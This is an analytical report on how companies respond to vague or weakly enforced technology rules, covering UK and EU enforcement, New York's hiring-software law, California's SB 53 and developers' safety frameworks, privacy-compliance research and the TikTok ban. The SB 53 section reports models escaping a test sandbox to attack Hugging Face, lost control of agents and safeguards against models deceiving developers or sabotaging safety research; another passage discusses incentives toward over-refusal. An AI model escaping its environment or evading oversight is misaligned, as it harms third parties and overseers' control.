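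Apple had made such a split six months before the letter. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered it to keep the ability to read customers' data in iCloud, its online storage service. Apple could not do this for customers who used Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys on their own devices. In February it withdrew the feature in Britain. Apple told customers there that ten kinds of data, including photos and backups, would lose this protection. It said its messages and video calls would stay fully encrypted and the feature would remain available everywhere else.

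The original order reportedly covered American citizens' data as well, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, so removing a feature only in Britain could not fully satisfy it. Days before the FTC sent its letters, the American intelligence chief announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. Britain then reportedly issued a second order covering only British customers, which Apple challenged in July 2026, according to CyberInsider's *Apple challenges new UK demand to access encrypted iCloud data*.

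Smaller sites made cruder choices. By October 2025, Ofcom, the British regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, had opened investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps (Ofcom, 2025). Two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, installed software that detects known images of child abuse. Four others blocked British visitors instead, and Ofcom closed those cases. A suicide forum also blocked British visitors, but at first its landing page promoted ways around the block. The message board 4chan ignored Ofcom's requests for information, the clearest example here of treating a rule as unenforced. None of these sites was on the FTC's list, and Ofcom had already singled them out, so they are a poor guide to how large platforms behave. They do show that a small company can block a whole country.

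### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

European and British regulators did not retreat after the letters. The European Commission rejected the charge of censorship within days, while Trump threatened sanctions over the DSA, according to TechRadar's *EU rejects claims of censorship targeting US tech giants* (2025). In December the Commission fined X, its first fine under the DSA. Shortly before Christmas the United States restricted visas for Breton and several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The fines continued and grew larger. In *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026), Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on free expression, calls the American accusations of censorship untrue.

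| Date | Company | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 4chan | £20,000 (Britain) | Ignored a request for information |
| December 2025 | X | €120 million (EU) | Misleading "verified" badges; poor access to data on advertisements |
| March 2026 | 4chan | £450,000 (Britain) | No age checks on pornography |
| May 2026 | Temu | €200 million (EU) | Inadequate assessment of risks from illegal products |
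| Mid-2026 | AliExpress | €550 million (EU) | Inadequate assessment and control of the same kind of risk |

None of the three European fines punished a company for leaving a particular post online. X was fined for breaching transparency duties, according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* reports that the Temu decision rested heavily on faults in a single risk assessment from 2024. By mid-2026 the Commission had accepted X's plan to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, according to datalawgy's newsletter *DSA tracker #10*. To avoid fines like these, a company would have done better to improve its risk assessments than to delete more posts.

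Ofcom had more trouble making its penalties effective. It could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. It had issued 16 fines against six companies, worth nearly £4 million in all, according to its announcement of the larger 4chan fine. 4chan refused to pay a total of £520,000, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. In *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026), Ofcom concedes that collecting money from a company without British assets is difficult. It also says it cannot ask a court to block a site merely for an unpaid fine, though it can if the site keeps breaching its other duties. A fine can therefore deter a large platform with offices and bank accounts in London but may have little effect on a company with no British assets.

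### Posts and models

American officials have begun to extend the censorship argument to AI. The House committee subpoenaed OpenAI in November 2025 as part of the same investigation. By August 2026 the FTC had proposed a policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls for the agency to withdraw the statement, arguing that the government should not decide what is true. A developer that adjusts a chatbot's answers to satisfy European rules could then face the same accusation of censorship as a platform that changes its guidelines.

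Like platforms, AI developers face unequal penalties that give them a reason to be too cautious. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the developer may face a lawsuit or a fine, but a user who receives an unnecessary refusal will rarely sue. The only pressure against excessive caution comes from customers who might leave for a competitor. A platform can wait for a complaint about a particular post and restore the post later if the complaint was wrong. A developer has to decide in advance how its model will handle whole classes of questions, so one doubtful rule can affect millions of conversations.

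Splitting a product by country can also be harder for an AI developer than for a platform, depending on which part of the product a rule concerns. A developer can cheaply change the filters, age checks, standing chatbot instructions and features in each country, much as Apple withdrew one storage option in Britain. The trained model, however, is shared by customers everywhere. Adjusting a finished model for one country costs far less than training another, but the developer then has to test and maintain an extra version. Adjustment may not be enough if the rule concerns the data used to train the model.

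Suppose, using invented figures, that a country brings a developer €20 million a year in revenue, a local filter costs €1 million and a separately trained model costs €100 million. If the country restricts what a chatbot may say, the developer will install the filter. If the country restricts the training data instead, a separate model would take five years to pay for itself, and the developer would probably replace it long before then. The developer is more likely to follow the country's rule everywhere, leave that market, or carry on and hope that nobody enforces the rule.

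## Measured compliance with rules written for AI

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, gave researchers an early chance to measure how companies respond to a rule written for AI. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants, like the product of the invented company Larkfield, but it applies to the employers who use the software, not to its makers. Each year an employer must hire an independent auditor to check the software for bias by race and gender. The employer must also post the results online and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

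### A law that employers apply to themselves

The duty applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer that gives the score 50% of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and references 25% each, needs an audit, but one that gives the score 30%, and interviews and references 35% each, does not. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's view that it falls outside the rules.

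For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, a situation they call "null compliance." An employer that posted nothing might not use the software the law covers, might have sent its notices by email, or might have decided that the law did not apply to it. It might also never have heard of the law, or have paid for an audit and kept the result private.

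The published audits are hard to interpret for the same reason. Auditors compare how often hiring software selects people from different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may have ratios that high, or employers with worse results may not have published their audits.

The city does not require any particular ratio. The 0.8 figure comes from a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, under which a lower ratio suggests possible discrimination. An employer that published a ratio of 0.7 would comply with the city's law but give evidence against itself to federal regulators and rejected applicants, and no federal agency had promised to protect employers that published. At one violation a day, an employer that didn't publish could face at most $547,500 a year in penalties under the city's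 law. A discrimination case could cost much more, so the researchers see a strong incentive for employers not to learn their ratios.

### What the city's inspectors missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. At first it relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state auditors found 17 possible ones that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors judged enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to a summary of the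 audit on the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The students had faced much the same obstacle.

The auditors called the 17 problems only potential breaches, so some may have been lawful. If all 17 were real, the department noticed about 6% of the breaches at companies it reviewed. An employer that broke the law would then expect to pay little more than $30,000, even at the highest yearly fine of $547,500, and less if it might not be reviewed. A 6% chance of being caught is also below the 10% evasion threshold in Raskolnikov's simulations.

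The department agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Advisers told employers to expect stricter enforcement, but little public evidence of it had appeared by late 2026. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the audit's findings as a main development under the law. In *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

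Vagueness made Larkfield more careful, but Local Law 144's vague scope makes a fine less likely, because an employer that publishes nothing could argue that the law does not cover it, and nobody routinely checks whether that is true. The cost of an audit and the fear of discrimination claims also give employers reasons not to publish, so the low numbers cannot be used to work out how much each cause matters.

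### Safety frameworks that developers write themselves

Developers of the most capable models have less room to argue that a law doesn't cover them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control and contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

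A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That maximum is no more than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company with these duties. The statute does not apply where federal law preempts it, which matters because the federal government has challenged state AI laws.

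The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a similar commitment. Signatories agree to write a "state-of-the-art" framework, assess it at least once a year and record any failure to follow it. They must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, unredacted access to each update within five business days. Each update must include a changelog describing how and why the framework changed.

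Both regimes hold a company to promises it largely words itself. If a developer promises to stop training once a model reaches a set score on a particular test, anyone with the score can tell whether it did, but a breach of a promise to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to prove. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less or by promising vaguely. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 also creates no systematic check on whether companies follow their frameworks. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

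### What the frameworks promise

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn partly from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Because at least one company had already made each of the commitments behind that 54%, unrealistic criteria cannot fully explain the low scores.

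Much of the weakness comes from vague language. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and several measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework under SB 53.

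These scores measure what companies have promised, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. Scoring also involves judgement, and one of the researchers had helped design the benchmark. The assessment appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it shows how vague developers' commitments were at that point, not how developers responded to the law.

### How the promises change

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how the same twelve developers revise their frameworks. Seven had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared successive versions commitment by commitment and counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, when a commitment applied, who had to act or how strong the obligation was. Zhu then asked whether a reader would learn of each change from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

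Across eight revisions with such an account, readers would have learned nothing about 30% of the material changes, and only that something in the general area had changed for another 34%. In the table, "loosened" covers commitments the developer weakened, removed or moved to another document. Changes that appear in neither of the next two columns are new commitments.

| Developer and revision | Material changes | Loosened | Tightened | Not clearly explained | Not mentioned at all |
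|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 4 | 86% | 62% |
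| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 71% | 25% |

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. With those included, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments loosened them. Developers also explained these changes less well, leaving 70% of the loosened commitments unclear to readers, compared with 52% of the tightened ones. In one framework, Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up research "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It replaced this with "historical rates" and dropped the number, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

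The effort of explaining changes cannot account for much of this. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest one, from 2.2 to 3.0. The marked-up copy that Zhu checked showed all five material changes, while the accompanying notes left two of them unclear. Such a copy takes little effort to produce, but neither California nor the EU requires one. A developer that publishes a general justification may therefore comply with SB 53 even if readers cannot tell what it has changed.

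The new duty does not seem to have made revisions clearer. Developers left 60% of material changes without a clear explanation in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after. With so few revisions, the difference is not evidence that the law made revisions less clear.

The 64% total is less certain than the 30%. Zhu used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to help sort the changes, and no second person independently checked the results. Two other Claude models that sorted a sample mostly agreed on which changes the developer had not mentioned, but often disagreed about whether it had announced a change fully or only partly. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and developers may have had good reason to loosen some commitments as they learned more about the risks.

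### The first alleged breaches

SB 53 allows a developer to loosen its framework but not to ignore it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring its framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first coding model with a "high" cybersecurity risk rating. The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have applied them.

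OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged having no definitive test for such independence. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

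OpenAI's defence was that a rule it had written was ambiguous. SB 53 excuses misleading statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for companies that fail to follow their own frameworks. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Other developers therefore learned little about whether a claim of ambiguity would protect them.

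The state reacted much more forcefully to an attack that July. OpenAI had switched off safety filters to measure how well its models could hack, and the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law's reporting duty was clear enough, but it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes this kind of evaluation.

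California opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued in November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, obstructed the investigation, and had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

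The complaint's cover page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A developer that considered only SB 53's $1 million limit would have underestimated its legal risk. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays". Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, suggested that extra requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. In 2025, OpenAI had warned California's governor that small companies often could not absorb compliance costs.

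### Quiet employers and watched developers

The Midas Project accused OpenAI within about a week of the model's release. In New York, nobody publicly identified the 17 possible problems until state auditors re-examined companies the city had already reviewed. There are so few leading AI developers that one researcher can collect nearly every public version of their frameworks, and journalists report on each major model release. Hardly anyone watches an ordinary employer's hiring software as closely.

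Public attention makes it easier to check what developers publish, but it doesn't show that SB 53 caused them to publish it. All twelve developers had issued frameworks before the statute took effect. New York's 18 audits are better evidence that a law changed behaviour, because Local Law 144 created the duty to publish them. However, they came from only 5% of the employers in the study.

Outsiders can see much less of what developers do internally. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A watchdog that reads frameworks and safety reports would have had little chance of noticing sooner. Audits by people with access to a company's systems would give better evidence, but SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, not to hire any.

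Clearer rules would have to differ by place. New York could require every employer that uses scoring software to declare it and state how much weight it gives the scores. Many employers that now disclose nothing would then either comply or visibly break the rule. California already defines fairly precisely who must comply, but to remove the kind of doubt that OpenAI relied on, the state would have to specify some of the tests and safeguards itself instead of letting developers word their own promises.

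## What companies say in surveys and interviews

California's law lets AI developers write their own safety promises. Companies have long had similar freedom under privacy law, where lawyers, engineers and compliance staff must work out what broad duties require. Researchers who interviewed these employees reached conflicting conclusions. Some found that a broad duty, backed by an active regulator, gave a company's privacy officer more influence than detailed paperwork rules did. Others found that companies used the same freedom to define compliance for themselves, often as paperwork.

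### Broad duties and influential officers

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers, the executives responsible for how a company handles personal data. At the time, critics considered American privacy law weak, incomplete and confusing. Yet the officers described the law as a minimum, and some called themselves "stewards" of customers' data. They were increasingly concerned with whether a use of data would violate customers' expectations, not only whether customers had clicked on a consent form.

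Berkeley scholars Bamberger and Mulligan credit this partly to the FTC, which had become a privacy regulator by applying its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Campaigners, the press, customers and a growing privacy profession added pressure. An open-ended duty can make a privacy officer valuable, because executives need someone to judge what the regulator and the public will tolerate next, rather than just fill in a fixed list of forms.

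For *Privacy in Europe* (2013), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the research to Germany, Spain and France, which then had separate national laws under an older EU directive. German data protection officers had growing responsibilities, and their firms spread privacy expertise across departments. In Spain, a "compliance mentality" hindered efforts to build privacy into the rest of the business, although some high-tech firms had begun to go beyond compliance. Bamberger and Mulligan called these lessons tentative. The publisher's summary of their later book, *Privacy on the Ground*, draws the same contrast, with rule-bound France and Spain tending towards compliance processes.

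### How paperwork becomes the standard

In *Working Law* (2016), the law and society scholar Lauren Edelman reached a bleaker conclusion about American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work but does not define it, so personnel managers and company lawyers interpreted the ban. They saw their task more as avoiding lawsuits than ending discrimination. They wrote policies, appointed diversity officers and set up complaints procedures, and their counterparts at other companies copied them. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) sets out this argument and applies it to privacy.

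In 1986 the Supreme Court suggested that a well-designed complaints procedure could help protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, and in 1998 it made such precautions part of a formal defence. According to Edelman, judges at first only mentioned a company's procedures, later counted them as evidence that it had not discriminated, and eventually sometimes treated them as sufficient evidence. An employer could appoint a diversity officer with no power and still look compliant. Edelman used the term legal endogeneity for this process, in which organisations come to shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

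This changes Larkfield's preference for thorough testing under the vague law. Suppose it can also spend €200,000 on a fairness policy, staff training and a complaints procedure, and that these impress the court enough to cut the chance of the €10 million fine from 40% to 15%. The expected cost of light testing then falls from €5 million to €2.7 million, below the €3 million cost of thorough testing. Larkfield switches to light testing, so the new policy and procedures lead it to do less testing for job applicants. Calfee and Craswell's model cannot produce this result because it assumes that a firm's own documents do not affect the legal standard.

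Waldman found signs of the same process in privacy, drawing on a survey, conferences, industry webinars, and interviews with engineers, lawyers, privacy staff and sellers of compliance software. A deputy general counsel said that many privacy programmes addressed risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". The FTC's own settlements had similar weaknesses. They used undefined terms such as "adequate" notice and required outside assessments that, unlike independent audits, could rest on the company's own assertions.

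Waldman acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers, and that talk of fines helps them get executives' attention. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) also quotes a dissenter who called it "a false conclusion" that assessments do not work.

### Why the interviews disagree

The two accounts agree about procedural rules but disagree about broad duties. On procedural rules, Bamberger and Mulligan found paperwork in the countries whose laws were most rule-bound, and Waldman warns that a clear duty to keep records lets companies use software to generate a paper trail instead of providing protection.

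The choice of interviewees explains some of the disagreement. Bamberger and Mulligan's first American study relied on officers whom their peers had named as industry leaders, so it shows what the best-regarded departments did. Waldman's earlier interviews with engineers found that at least some of them thought about privacy more narrowly than the privacy office did, and often put speed and efficiency first. Both descriptions could be accurate for the same company. But Bamberger and Mulligan told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed engineers and others in the same firms, so the samples overlapped more than this suggests. Waldman describes their book as a study of nine leading professionals, whereas IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'* quotes them as having done "scores of interviews".

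The regulator's activity is harder to assess. The FTC brought only about ten privacy cases a year by its own count, so any single company had little reason to expect one. Lawyers nevertheless studied its settlements as a guide to the law, and the embarrassment of a public settlement could hurt a company far more than any penalty. Among the German privacy policies, the state authorities' budgets made no significant difference to what firms disclosed, which gives little support to the idea that a better-funded regulator changes much. However, a budget measures an authority's capacity, not how often firms hear from it.

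An officer's rank could matter too, but it may be a result of how seriously the company already takes privacy. A company that takes privacy seriously will probably appoint someone senior, and that person will probably report having influence. Rank also proves little about products, because an influential officer with a large staff could still produce mostly documents.

To settle the question, researchers would need to count how often privacy teams changed or stopped designs, and compare the counts at similar firms under broad and detailed rules. Interviews alone do not provide those counts. Three of Waldman's interviewees felt that the privacy team did not really want to get in the way, but none could know how often it had done so elsewhere in the company.

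The researchers' supporters also had some interest in the outcome. Nokia and Intel contributed to Bamberger and Mulligan's project, and IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, paid for Waldman's travel to one of its conferences. This support doesn't discredit the findings, and Waldman's conclusions don't flatter IAPP's members.

### Arguing for a responsible-AI budget

The 2026 review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* offers the broadest evidence from AI companies. Its nine researchers, five of them at Microsoft Research, read 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

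Staff who want time and money for responsible-AI work use several arguments with their managers. They promise to make the work less laborious, point to the company's reputation and long-term profit, or show that customers are asking for it. They also cite current and expected laws, which make the work a condition of doing business when it might otherwise look like an optional ethical project. The prospect of scrutiny has led companies to write internal policies and create specialist jobs before any enforcement began.

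This fits Bamberger and Mulligan's account, in which outside pressure strengthens the people inside a company who argue for caution. But more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development, and small companies find it especially hard to support. So although expected regulation can be one of the best arguments for funding this work, the funding may still be inadequate.

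Money and formal duties do not guarantee that practice changes. Some studies found that companies in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the skills to do it. Studies published since 2023 describe more established testing procedures, but staff still worry that the work is turning into box-ticking. The researchers cite Edelman and Waldman and warn that symbolic compliance may already be emerging in AI.

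The review cannot show whether uncertainty about a rule strengthens specialists' case for a budget, since a manager may fund a compliance team simply because a known duty will be expensive. More than 100 of the studies report that policies, guidelines and tools are too abstract or general to apply directly to real products, so teams presumably spend some of their budget on interpreting them. A clear rule would free that money, but it might also remove specialists' best reason for requesting it.

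Most of the studies also predate the widespread use of generative AI in industry or do not focus on it. The researchers call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, whose speed and public visibility may make them behave differently from other companies. Findings about a bank's credit-scoring team are weak evidence of how a large developer interprets the rules for general-purpose models.

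### Why companies abandon AI systems

Legal doubt might stop some projects altogether. *To Build or Not to Build?* examined why organisations drop AI systems, using a literature review and two sets of cases. The two sets pointed to very different reasons.

The first came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. The researchers identified 91 entries, out of 2,109, in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed in about 40% of these. Ethical concerns, which contributed in 81 of the 91, and pressure from the public or other outsiders were both more common. The legal concerns often involved data protection or established rules for particular sectors, such as bans on discrimination in housing and hiring, so these cases provide little evidence about vagueness in laws written for AI.

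The second set came from a survey of people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and kept 28 responses, which described 12 abandoned systems and five that the respondent thought the organisation should have abandoned. Problems in development, such as poor data or weak performance, played a part in 14 of the 17 cases, and shortages of money, time or expertise in nine. Only one respondent cited a legal concern. That respondent was describing a tool to support software engineers, and also ticked every other category of reason on the form.

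The difference probably reflects when each project ended. The database covers systems that attracted public criticism, and 85% of the abandoned ones were already in use, so regulators, journalists and customers could see them. Most of the surveyed projects failed earlier for ordinary internal reasons. But 17 cases from volunteers cannot show that legal doubt is rare, and people seldom remember or report an idea that a lawyer discouraged in its first week.

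The study also leaves out some of the behaviour most relevant to conflicting rules. The researchers did not count a system as abandoned if the company stopped using it in one place but kept it elsewhere. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. A chatbot withheld from Europe but sold in America would also fall outside the 91 cases. The idea that companies avoid building in regions with stricter rules comes from the literature review, and the study gives no count of companies that did so.

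Public explanations can also be incomplete, because an organisation with several true reasons for a decision may give only the least embarrassing one. When Stanford withdrew its language model Alpaca, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it, although critics had worried about misinformation.

### Surveys about the EU AI Act

Surveys can reach more firms than interviews, but their wording and sponsor affect what they measure. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite a growing number of studies and surveys that link uncertainty over AI rules to hesitant investment and uneven preparation for compliance. One source is a 2024 survey on the AI Act's impact by Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on regulation. They do not report its sample, questions or figures, so the citation alone does not show how many firms hesitated or why. The Act's main duties did not yet apply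 in 2024, so respondents could only predict how it would affect them.

Trade bodies and vendors commission many of these surveys. A trade body gains if its members appear to be struggling with unclear rules, and a vendor gains if firms look unprepared and in need of help. Waldman shows how a sponsor's interest can shape what a study examines, using a report on the GDPR by IAPP and TrustArc, a privacy compliance company. The report ranked parts of the law by the risk that non-compliance posed to the company, whereas the law is concerned with risks to the people whose data the company holds.

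A survey's wording matters even when its sponsor is neutral. The question "How well prepared do you feel?" measures confidence. A firm may feel ready because it has tested its systems, because it has interpreted the law leniently, or because it wrongly believes the law does not cover it. Many of the students who wrote explanations of a medical AI system, for instance, wrongly claimed to have followed the policy. Asking whether a firm has listed its AI systems, named a responsible person or finished a particular test would produce answers an auditor could check.

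Few surveys ask firms what they would have done under a clear rule that cost as much as their current precautions, although the answers would separate the effect of legal uncertainty from that of compliance costs. Suppose a trade body asks 100 firms whether legal uncertainty has made them delay an AI product in the EU, and 60 say yes. It then asks those 60 whether they would still have delayed under a clear rule that cost as much as the precautions they now think necessary. If 45 say yes, uncertainty accounts for only 15 of the delays. The trade body could truthfully report that 60% of firms blamed uncertainty, but a clear rule with the same costs would have prevented only a quarter of the delays.

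The figures are invented, but the 15 firms are plausible. Larkfield spent €3 million on thorough testing, which guaranteed that it would meet the vague law. A real firm may spend as much and still face some chance of a fine, so a clear rule at the same price would be worth more to it. Asking firms a further question about a clear rule that is cheap to follow would show how much of their complaint is a request for weaker obligations.

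### Threats to leave and actual departures

An executive gives up nothing by saying in a survey that the company may leave Europe. The same is true of the American managers who described their budgets after reading about proposed AI rules, and of companies that sign open letters asking for a delay to the AI Act. Such statements may be sincere, but a company can change its plans once it calculates how much revenue it would lose.

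Research on what happened after the GDPR took effect offers a rough check on companies' warnings that they will leave Europe. Hardly any popular websites blocked European visitors, while many low-earning apps disappeared from Google's app store. Popular sites had European readers to lose and could often comply just by removing some third-party services. A warning about leaving Europe is therefore less credible from a large AI developer than from a small one with few European customers. A large developer might still withhold a single feature, which costs much less than leaving.

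Surveys can also miss firms that have already closed or left the market. The makers of a small app that closed in 2018 are unlikely to belong to a trade body or answer its questionnaire two years later. The firms that remain may exaggerate their readiness to leave. To compare firms' stated plans with their actions, a researcher would ask which products they plan to withhold from Europe, then check a year or two later which of those products were on sale there, including those of firms that no longer reply.

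## Cases where officials set aside their own rule: TikTok and India

In January 2025 the US president told companies they could disregard a law the Supreme Court had upheld three days earlier. In March 2024 an Indian minister narrowed his own ministry's demand in a post on X, three days after the ministry made it. Because these dates are public, outsiders can compare what companies did with what officials had told them by then, whereas a survey can only ask companies what they would do in such a position.

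### The ban and the order to ignore it

TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. Members of Congress feared that China's government could use it to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business, with one 90-day extension allowed only if a sale was under way. After the deadline, the law forbade American app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok and set fines of up to $5,000 per user, although these companies had no control over whether ByteDance sold.

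The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). After that, the law's requirements were clear, but there was still a lot of enforcement ambiguity because Donald Trump was about to take office and had indicated that he would try to keep TikTok running.

Late on 18 January TikTok went offline in the United States, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. Apple cited its duty to follow the law wherever it operates and withdrew 11 other ByteDance apps. Axios' *TikTok goes dark and disappears from app stores* (2025) reported that President Biden had declined to enforce the ban on his last day, which left the decision to Trump. Rozenshtein's *The TikTok Ban Withers Away* (2025) reports that Oracle and Akamai, which hosted the service, also stopped serving it but resumed on the evening of 19 January. Trump's campaign had reportedly assured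 them they would face no liability. Trump was not yet president, and his campaign had no authority over the Justice Department.

On 20 January Trump ordered the department not to enforce the law for 75 days and to tell the companies in writing that they had not violated it. Apple and Google still did not restore TikTok to their app stores until 13 February.

This delay makes a rough natural experiment. All four companies faced the same statute, the same fine per user and the same presidential order, yet two resumed before the order existed and two held out for 24 days after it. The size of the possible fine helps explain why anyone would hold out. At $5,000 for each of 170 million users, it could reach $850 billion. If an app store put the chance of having to pay that at one in 10,000, its expected fine would still be $85 million, so restoring the app would make sense only if TikTok were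 worth more than that to the store. With a fine this large, the chance has to fall almost to zero before a careful firm ignores the rule, whereas halving it was enough in the earlier example.

### What the Justice Department wrote

The Department of Justice's letters did not become public until July 2025, after the *New York Times* and Tony Tan, a software engineer, had sued for them. The department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025) contains letters to ten companies.

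James McHenry, the acting Attorney General, wrote the earliest letters on 30 January, to Apple, Google, Microsoft and Fastly. He told each company that it had committed no violation and incurred no liability, and that it could continue to serve TikTok until 5 April. Apple and Google did not restore the app. Apple wrote back on 8 February, and Google sent an email two days later.

Pamela Bondi, by then the Attorney General, answered both on 11 February. She extended the promise to ByteDance's other apps and wrote that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" over conduct up to 5 April. Both companies restored TikTok two days later.

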